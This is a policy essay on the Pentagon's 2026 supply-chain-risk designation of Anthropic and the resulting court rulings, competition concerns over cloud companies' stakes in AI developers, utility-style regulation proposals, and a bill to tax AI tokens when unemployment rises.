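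In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI made possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

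Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs had begun to stop using Claude.

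### What the designation does

Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant sabotaged equipment in military networks. Hegseth's formal letters, dated 3 March, used both the 2010 provision, now Section 3252 of the military code, and Section 4713 of the procurement code, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Mondaq.

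The legal effect was much narrower than Hegseth's post implied. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon bar a company from supplying its national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, directly or as a subcontractor. It doesn't let the defense secretary bar the company from supplying other agencies or tell contractors to stop dealing with it.

Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to answer customers' emails, to help write software for a military radar, and as a component of the radar itself. Hegseth's post would have banned all three uses. The Justice Department told the court that the Section 3252 designation would not prevent a contractor from using Claude for its other work, or even as an ordinary tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Only the radar component was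 clearly covered by the designation. But a contractor that read the post in February had every reason to drop Claude entirely before government lawyers clarified that it could keep the other uses.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban in California. On 27 August 2026 the court ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, which the First Amendment protects. It also ruled that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the government imposed such penalties.

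The Pentagon's only justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the government backed away from this in court. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The court concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

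The Section 4713 designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where a panel declined in April to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having courts manage how the military buys AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas thought it was the defense secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

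The outcomes differ partly because the laws differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate one. Section 4713 is therefore easier to apply to an American company that has done nothing hostile. According to Bot Mutiny, the risk the majority accepted came from the Pentagon and its contractors continuing to build Claude into military systems. This need not contradict the California findings, because Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery but controls how it trains the next one.

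But every AI developer controls how it trains its models. If that control is enough to create a risk, without any sign of bad intent, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI or Google just as easily. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The technology trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer be sure what conduct might count as a risk.

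On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and reports its complaint that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though a court has found the parallel designation unconstitutional.

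### Whether a company may set terms for the military

Many people side with Hegseth on the principle, whatever they think of his methods, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Amodei. Michael also gave a practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. No commander could work that way in combat. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

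This argument would be strong if the military had no other suppliers. If the three leading developers all refused the same uses, a few executives would in effect be making defence policy. But Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse to sell for certain purposes but could not stop the military from pursuing them, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

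The principle that elected government should decide therefore justifies ending the contract, which even the California court said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not justify ordering the company's other customers to leave. It also gives Congress a reason to write rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, since an "all lawful uses" term protects citizens only as well as the law does.

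### Executive power over AI companies

Conner thinks the greater danger is a president who controls releases in secret. The administration could declare the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical. The California ruling is stronger evidence because a court examined the record and found that officials had used a security power to punish a critic.

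It is less clear that Commerce acted for the same reason. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote that outsiders could not tell whether the June order was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Some evidence counts against a vendetta. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and officials also held back OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon. The NSA had also reportedly begun using Mythos in April despite the designation. Conner himself allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Lutnick gave no reason and followed no published standard, so outsiders could not distinguish a justified intervention from an abuse.

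People who want more regulation and people who want less both criticized that secrecy. The free-market R Street Institute objected to a government "kill-switch" that anyone's report of a flaw could trigger. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases if Congress set out a transparent and fair process. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote to override the president. Several bills would create a regulator with this kind of power.

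A statute would not remove the risk of abuse. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warned before the June order that any checkpoint new models had to pass would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. It preferred to build on the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted since 2024. But voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic, which had given officials early access to its model and helped them look for weaknesses before Commerce intervened.

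Much would depend on how quickly a law forced the government to defend its decision. Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling on Hegseth's first designation, and Commerce withdrew its controls a week after the first lawsuit. A right to sue is of little use against a restriction that lasts 18 days. Companies would be better protected if any emergency block expired within a few days unless officials convinced a judge to extend it. The government could still act on a Friday evening if a model were dangerous.

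## Competition law and the proposal to regulate AI developers like utilities

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because it was worried about the model's capabilities, whereas competition authorities worry about how a company can harm its customers and rivals. In AI, they have most closely examined investments by Amazon, Google and Microsoft in OpenAI and Anthropic, because these investors also rent computers to the developers and sell their own AI models.

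### What the cloud companies got for their money

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, ordered the five companies to hand over documents about their partnerships. It did so under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later its staff published their findings, with business secrets removed, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

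The investors required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' own cloud services. Anthropic, for example, reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years as part of the deal for Amazon's first $4 billion investment. Amazon could expect its cash back as revenue and would still own part of Anthropic. One cloud company wrote internally that it risked little even if its partner ran out of money, because it could use the computers itself or rent them to someone else.

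Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Other terms required equal treatment, so at least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud. This stopped the developer from using a better model to attract customers who would buy from it directly.

The cloud companies also gained detailed information about firms they competed with. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In a summary of the study, the FTC quoted a cloud company that valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into AI infrastructure needs.

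Leaving a cloud provider would have been slow even without a contract. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design chips that customers can only rent from them, so a developer that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite some of that software to leave.

The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they gathered no evidence from customers or from developers outside the partnerships. Their last main section listed possible harms, such as a cloud company holding back compute from its partner's rivals. The Republican commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the study, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His caution was reasonable, since three partnerships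 are limited evidence about a whole industry. But he also wanted the FTC to prevent big technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to blunt competition from them. Trump made him chairman three days later. That August, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the study's significance under the new administration was still uncertain.

### How the deals have changed

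The sums have grown greatly since the FTC study. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from the FTC, and the 2026 figures for Anthropic come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and the figure for Amazon's stake comes from Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI's spending commitment is taken from 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

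| Investor and developer | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested; OpenAI to spend "billions" on Microsoft's cloud | 27% stake; OpenAI to spend a further $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested; Anthropic to spend at least $4 billion | 14.6% stake, non-voting; Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested; Anthropic to spend at least $3 billion | 13.4% stake, non-voting; Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
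| Amazon and OpenAI | No investment | $50 billion invested, for a stake of about 5% |

Microsoft has lost most of its exclusive rights to OpenAI's products and technology. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud, although they will normally appear on Microsoft's first. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but OpenAI may now license it to others. OpenAI will still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) reported that the share is 20%, citing a CNBC source.

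The spending commitments now bind the developers more than exclusivity did. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google the money "regardless of actual usage", so it would pay twice if it moved its work to a cheaper cloud. Amazon says Anthropic's commitment covers future generations of Amazon's own chips, which also makes leaving technically harder. Other suppliers have tied themselves to Anthropic through loans. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes under which the chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent, and a term that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

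Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that its founders set up holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But a cloud company hardly needs votes to pressure a developer if it supplies the developer's computers and brings in its customers. Lichtenberg reports that 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through the three big cloud companies' marketplaces, compared with 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that these sales let the cloud companies see its prices. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the study, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

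Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. 24matins reported that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its OpenAI agreements in a single quarter of 2026, nearly 11% of its revenue. Microsoft would therefore suffer badly if OpenAI failed or left.

The cloud companies have also invested in competing developers. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) that Microsoft had invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral as well as OpenAI. Such investments give the developers more sources of money and compute. Amazon now owns part of both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI cuts its prices and takes customers from Anthropic, Amazon loses at least as much on its Anthropic stake as it gains on its OpenAI stake. Amazon cannot order either company to stop competing, but it has less reason than an investor in only one of them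 to help that company undercut the other.

### British and European action

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships and took none of them further. British merger law applies only if the investor gains at least "material influence" over a business large enough in Britain. The CMA decided in 2024 that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The European Commission had also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Merger rules focus on shares and board seats, so they can fail to cover the power an investor has over a company that has promised it $100 billion of business.

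Both authorities have since relied more on newer laws that regulate large platforms in advance. In July 2025 the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for both. That October the CMA gave Google a special status in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's AI summaries but not for its Gemini assistant.

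In November 2025, the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. In December it opened a case against Meta, which had changed its terms to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp's business service. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore access while the case continued. In January 2026 it had also begun specifying how Google must let competing AI assistants use the Android features that Gemini uses. Another EU law, the Data Act, will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch provider from January 2027.

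These measures mostly target companies that were powerful long before ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic stand to benefit from several of them. If regulators keep WhatsApp and Android open to rival chatbots, Meta and Google will find it harder to use their control of people's phones and messages to win in AI. None of these measures would give a customer a right to buy a particular model.

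### Why the market might concentrate

A model costs about the same to develop whether ten customers use it or ten million. If a developer spends F on research and training, sells Q units of text and pays c to serve each one, its average cost is F/Q + c. Suppose two developers each spend $6 billion a year on research and training and pay $1 to serve a million tokens. One sells 10,000 trillion tokens a year, so its average cost is $1.60 per million. The other sells 2,000 trillion, so its average cost is $4. If the larger company charges $2, it makes a profit, but the smaller one would lose money at that price. Anthropic fits this pattern of high fixed costs, since it spends most of its compute budget on research.

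Compute is also scarce. FTC staff found in one cloud company's internal documents that in 2023 the company could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts. The shortage has since affected leading developers. Anthropic (2026) admitted in April that rapid growth had made Claude less reliable at busy times. A developer with a decade of compute under contract can survive a shortage that would stop a newcomer.

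Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj made 2024's most careful prediction of market concentration in *Old Moats for New Models*. They argued that a developer cannot keep its methods secret for long, because staff move and rivals copy. The profits then usually go to whoever controls the other things an invention needs, which economists call complementary assets. For AI these include compute, private training data and feedback from many users. They expected a few large companies to control these assets and newcomers to end up making applications, much as start-ups make apps for phones that Apple and Google control.

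Customers may find it hard to leave an AI developer. A firm that has connected a model to its files, written hundreds of instructions for it and trained its staff to use it will put up with a somewhat worse or more expensive product. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi compare this to search, where Microsoft spent billions on Bing without ending Google's dominance. Officials from competition agencies told them the agencies had missed how such markets tip towards one winner. They concluded that it is "far easier to keep markets contestable than to try to restore contestability".

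### The evidence of rivalry

So far, however, no developer has kept a comfortable lead. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of the competition in September 2023, but that by November 2024 seventeen developers had models that beat it. They included young companies as well as established giants such as Google and Meta.

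This shows that know-how spreads fast, as Azoulay and his colleagues had expected. It is weaker evidence that the leaders face competition, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by November 2024, and surpassing a rival's old model is easier than matching its new one.

More companies have entered the market since. Microsoft began selling its own models in June 2026. In *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Sweezy (2026) linked this to the looser agreement with OpenAI. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American ones by some months, which limits how long an American company can charge extra for any given level of ability. They offer less protection from high prices to customers who need the best model, such as a bank looking for flaws in its software before criminals find them.

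Chatbot use looks much more concentrated. Abbott and Marar report that ChatGPT's share was 61.3% in December 2025, Gemini's 14.6% and Microsoft Copilot's 12.6%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares. These three alone give about 4,130, and under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on OpenAI's models, so the figure for model developers was higher still.

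But Anthropic, which had at most 11.5% of chatbot use in that count, had higher revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. It sells mostly to businesses, which choose suppliers differently from individual chatbot users. A competition authority would therefore find a near-monopoly if it studied only chatbots, but a leader overtaken within a year if it studied sales to software companies.

The evidence on prices is also mixed. Both companies were cutting prices or offering discounts in 2026, yet Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described businesses suffering from "sticker shock", and Sam Altman called their worry about costs the fairest criticism of AI. Bills can rise while prices fall if customers use far more tokens than before. A customer whose price per token halves while its use quadruples pays twice as much, and the higher bill alone is no sign of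 market power.

The Mercatus paper is mainly about training data, and it makes a good case that data does not keep newcomers out, because they can license it, collect it from the web or generate it. The paper is weaker on compute. Abbott and Marar answer worries about cost by pointing to the investment that independent developers had raised by March 2024, such as $553 million for Mistral and $5 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic now spends more than $5 billion on compute in six months. It can do so partly because Amazon and Google have invested in it, which makes it an awkward example of a company that entered the market without help from the largest technology companies.

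### Measurements that would settle the argument

The usual legal test is whether a company could profitably raise its price by 5% or 10%. That depends on how many customers would leave and how much profit the company makes on each sale. If a developer keeps 60 cents of every extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer, a 5% price rise becomes unprofitable once the developer loses about 8% of its sales (5 divided by 65). A developer with high margins therefore lacks market power if even one customer in ten would readily switch.

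Nobody outside the companies knows how many would. The measurements below would help to decide between the two accounts.

| Measurement | What concentration would look like | What rivalry would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the third-best developer to match the best model | Grows from year to year | Stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Share of a large customer's work that moves when a better model appears | Small, even after months | Large, within weeks |
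| Price of a finished task, such as a repaired piece of code | Stops falling when rivals drop behind | Keeps falling with costs |
| Profit on serving customers, leaving out research | Stays high after rivals catch up | Falls when rivals catch up |
| Terms on which cloud companies rent compute | Worse for their partners' rivals | Much the same for similar customers |
| New developers reaching the frontier | Only with a cloud company's money | Some without it |

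The second and fifth matter most because they bear on customer lock-in and on the harm that the FTC's staff feared. Using the same power it used in 2024, the FTC could order the cloud companies to hand over their rental terms and the developers to hand over their switching data. This time the orders should also cover customers and the developers that have no cloud partner. This would take perhaps a year, and the results would be worth having before Congress chose any of the heavier remedies.

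### The antimonopoly case and the reply

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the best-known case for regulating the AI market in advance. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that AI is concentrated at several levels, from chips and cloud computing to the models themselves, and that the same few companies operate at more than one level. Ordinary competition cases come after the damage and take years, so Narechania and Sitaraman would rather use the rules that America developed for railways, telephones and electricity, along with public alternatives to the private companies. Besides high prices, they worry that a few companies will decide which innovations reach the public, that the economy will depend on too few suppliers, and that concentrated private wealth will turn into political power.

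Abbott and Marar reply that a high cost of entry, such as a new airline's need to buy aircraft, is not in itself a fault in the market. In their view, a cost counts as a barrier only if it hurts consumers more than the remedy would. They object to two ideas they attribute to Narechania and Sitaraman. They think that forcing platforms to share data with rivals would discourage anyone from building such platforms, and that flat bans on some mergers and business practices would stop useful deals along with bad ones. They add that existing law on monopolies and exclusive contracts can deal with companies that shut out rivals.

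Their position is weak because it relies on existing law, which rarely helps a firm that a developer refuses to serve and does nothing about the political power that worries Narechania and Sitaraman. But Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal has a problem too. They wrote in 2024, when OpenAI was the clear leader, and rules designed around that market would have focused on the wrong company two years later.

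### How each remedy would work

Under common carriage, a developer would have to publish its prices, speeds and conditions and sell to anyone who met the conditions. It could not give its own coding tool a new model weeks before selling the same model to a competing tool, and OpenAI could not have dropped Cursor just because a rival bought it. A developer could still offer discounts for large orders if every customer of the same size got them. It would also need a published rule for shortages, such as a queue, because it could not meet its duty to serve everyone when it ran out of chips.

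Structural separation would remove a company's motive to treat competitors unfairly, rather than policing the unfair treatment. A railway that owns a coal mine has reason to charge other mines more, so in 1906 Congress barred railways from hauling most goods they had produced themselves. Separating cloud computing from AI models would make Google give up either its cloud business or DeepMind, and would make Amazon and Microsoft sell their shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Separating models from applications would make Anthropic sell Claude Code. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on the AI companies' stock also includes a separation clause.

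The second of these lines is very hard to draw, because nobody can say exactly where the model ends and ChatGPT begins. The first is clearer but could cut off funding for AI developers. Amazon and Google have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic. Now that Anthropic can raise money on the stock market, it may no longer need theirs, but the next newcomer probably will. A milder version would let the cloud companies keep their shares but bar their model-building staff from seeing their partners' data.

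Interoperability rules would require competing products to work together, so that customers could switch easily. A business could export its stored instructions, files and usage records in a common format and send the same requests to another developer's model. Such a rule would cost little, and software that switches between models already exists. Switching would still take some work, because two models given the same instructions behave differently, and a bank would have to test everything again before it changed supplier.

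Price regulation is the most intrusive of the traditional tools. An American utility regulator usually sets prices to cover a company's running costs, annual depreciation and a fair profit on the money invested. If an AI company had $8 billion in annual running costs, $4 billion in depreciation and $20 billion invested, and the regulator allowed a 10% return, the company could collect $14 billion a year. If it sold 7,000 trillion tokens that year, the average price would be $2 per million.

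A regulator can set a utility-style price correctly only if it knows how long the developer's investment will last. If it lets a developer recover the cost of a $3 billion training run over three years, at $1 billion a year, and a rival releases a better model after nine months, the customers leave and the developer has recovered only $750 million. Allowing one year instead would have meant a far higher price from the start. Regulated companies also earn more by investing more, which gives them a reason to build unnecessary data centres.

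A publicly run alternative would give people another option without regulating the private companies. The state could own data centres and rent compute to universities and small firms, or train a model itself. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained on a public supercomputer and made available for anyone to download. It was much weaker than the best commercial models, and other public models probably would be too, mainly because of limited funding. Anthropic's compute bill for six months was about as large as the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation. A public model a year behind the best could still serve schools, courts and local government, which rarely need the newest model and may care more that nobody can withdraw the one they use.

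### Telephones, railways and AI models

The comparison with railways fits one complaint very well, that AI developers can favour their own products, or those of investors they answer to, over the products of start-ups they supply. In the nineteenth century railways gave large shippers such as Standard Oil secret discounts that ruined smaller competitors, and in 1887 Congress responded by requiring published rates and forbidding unjust discrimination. These start-ups are in much the same position as a small oil refiner whose railway favoured Standard Oil.

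The comparison with utilities is weaker on customer choice. A farmer in 1887 often had one railway within reach, and a household in 1960 had one telephone company. Laying a second set of tracks or wires beside the first would have been wasteful. A business in 2026 can reach half a dozen capable AI models over the same internet connection and use several at once. Developers do duplicate each other's training at great expense, but customers appear to value the resulting competition.

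Telephone calls also stayed much the same for decades, so a regulator could define the service and check that everyone got it. AI developers replace their models every few months. A hearing on the fair price of Claude Fable 5 could easily take most of a year, and Anthropic would have stopped selling the model by the time it ended. A rule against discrimination would stay useful longer than a set price, because it only requires that similar customers get the same terms.

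The comparison with utilities is weakest on safety refusals. Telephone companies connected calls without asking what the callers would say. Anthropic and OpenAI inspect requests and refuse some, and most people would want them to keep refusing to help attack a water supply. Railways are a closer parallel because American railways must carry dangerous chemicals such as chlorine even when they would rather not. Regulators dealt with the danger by setting rules for tank cars and handling. But a working method of attack can spread anywhere once a model has written it down, unlike a tank of chlorine shipped to a known address.

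A duty to serve would need exceptions, and a developer could use any of them to turn away a competitor. The regulator could require the developer to publish its grounds for refusal, explain each refusal and let the customer appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos eventually had published criteria but no outside appeal. An appeals body would have to understand the model's dangers well enough to overrule the company, and decide within days.

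Rules meant to restrain a monopoly have also ended up protecting established companies. American regulators let AT&T forbid its customers to connect other companies' equipment to the telephone network until 1968. In 1935 Congress put the trucking industry under the railways' regulator, which then limited price competition from trucks. In AI, the costs of filing prices and defending refusals to serve customers would burden a newcomer with 50 staff much more than Google, so a sensible law would exempt developers below a certain size.

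Cloud computing resembles the old utilities more closely than AI models do. Three companies supply most of it, data centres last for many years, and an hour on a given chip is a much more standardized product than a model's answer. Cloud companies can also usually serve customers without judging each request, so a duty to treat customers alike would conflict with fewer safety refusals. Requiring Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rent compute to their partners' rivals on published, equal terms would address the harm that FTC staff described most concretely. The requirement would leave model developers free to choose their customers, and it would not help people who have lost their jobs.

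## The bill to tax AI tokens when unemployment rises

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI companies to pay for new jobs. On 6 August 2026, he introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House. According to its official title, the bill would tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and set up a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Common Dreams reports that Casar modeled the agency on the Works Progress Administration, which gave millions of Americans jobs in the 1930s.

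### What the bill taxes and who pays

The bill would tax companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude) or sell access to them. Because the tax is an excise tax, a company would owe it whether or not it made a profit. Casar's office explained in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that each company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the starting rates are 2% of the value of the tokens and 3% of the revenue from AI services.

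PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary of the bill, describes the two calculations. The token calculation uses the fair market value of all the tokens a company processes. The revenue calculation uses what customers pay for AI services, plus some dealings with affiliated companies. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

Because the token rate is lower, the token calculation gives the larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services and also processes $8 billion worth of tokens for free chatbot users. If the free tokens count, the developer owes 2% of $18 billion, or $360 million, because that is more than 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. Casar gave a different reason for having two calculations in a New York Times interview, reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax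 A.I. tokens* (2026), saying he wanted to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody is selling access to the model, so the company itself would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. A bank that replaced call-centre staff with a Chinese open-weight model would owe the tax, but it would probably owe nothing for using the same model to search its archives.

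### The unemployment trigger

The tax would apply even while unemployment was low. According to PRIA, the rates depend on U-4, an official measure that counts unemployed people and those who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the ordinary unemployment rate. The tax rates stay at 2% and 3% while U-4 is at or below 5%; above that, they rise by a formula. With ordinary unemployment at 4.1% in October 2026, companies would have started on the lowest rates.

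Casar told the New York Times that the tax would increase if AI began to cause serious job losses, but U-4 rises whatever the cause of the losses. The pandemic pushed unemployment to almost 15% in April 2020, and a formula like this one would have raised the tax even though AI companies had nothing to do with it. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in a national emergency such as another pandemic, but perhaps not in an ordinary recession. The tax also may not rise in response to some harm that AI does cause, such as graduates settling for worse jobs.

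A trigger tied only to AI job losses would be fairer, but no reliable count of them exists, and employers would have reason to change what they reported once a tax depended on it. Neither side can easily manipulate the unemployment figure.

### Anthropic's third quarter under the tax

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If all of that revenue were taxable, a 3% tax would come to $510 million. If Anthropic paid the tax without raising its prices, its loss would almost double to $1,077 million.

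The federal corporate income tax takes 21% of profits, so it would raise nothing from a quarter like that one. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) makes this point about the leading AI companies in general. The gap between the profits tax and a revenue tax narrows when a company makes a profit. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of about $11.6 billion. The profits tax could have raised at most $205 million, before any deduction for past losses, while a 3% revenue tax would have raised about $347 million.

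Anthropic would probably try to pass the tax on to its customers. To keep $10 from a sale after a 3% tax, it would have to charge $10.31. The table shows what would have happened in the third quarter if customers had bought the same amount regardless of price.

| | No price rise | Prices up 1.5% | Prices up 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $17.00 billion | $17.26 billion | $17.53 billion |
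| Tax collected | $510 million | $518 million | $526 million |
| Anthropic's operating loss | $1,077 million | $830 million | $567 million |

With the full price rise, customers would pay the whole tax, and Anthropic would lose no more than it did without the tax if they kept buying as much. But some would buy less. Suppose Anthropic keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer. If the higher price reduced its sales by 5%, or $850 million, its profit would fall by $510 million, the same as if it had paid the tax itself. So passing on the whole tax would make sense only if Anthropic expected to lose less than 5% of its sales.

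### Shareholders, customers and workers

The company that pays the tax to the Treasury may pass some or all of it on to customers through higher prices. Economists call this split the incidence of the tax, and it depends on which side can more easily avoid the tax. For a small tax in a competitive market, customers bear a share equal to S ÷ (S + D). If the price rose by 1%, S is the percentage by which sellers would increase supply, and D is the percentage by which customers would cut their purchases. If S is 3 and D is 1, customers bear three quarters of the tax.

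Every large developer would owe this tax, so a customer could not escape it by moving from Claude to GPT. That makes the elasticity of demand, D, small and pushes the cost towards customers. A chip shortage pushes the cost towards developers, because a developer that cannot get more compute can hardly change how much it sells, which makes the elasticity of supply, S, small too. If S is 0.5 and D is 1.5, customers bear a quarter of the tax and the developer's shareholders bear most of the rest. The tax could therefore fall mainly on shareholders during a shortage and mainly on customers a few years later, when there are enough data centres.

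Most of Anthropic's customers are businesses, which would pass on some of the cost. They might raise prices, accept lower profits, use fewer tokens or hold down pay. The effect on workers depends on what the AI does. A higher price for the model makes a call-centre employee whose job it could take slightly safer, but it also makes a programmer who uses it as a tool slightly more expensive to employ, and some of that cost may come out of her pay. Payroll records suggest that young people's employment has suffered mainly where AI does the task for the user, but the bill would tax both uses at the same rate. It takes account of the employer's purpose only for open-weight models.

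### How many jobs the tax could pay for

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration. States, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, housing and local news. According to PRIA, each job would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

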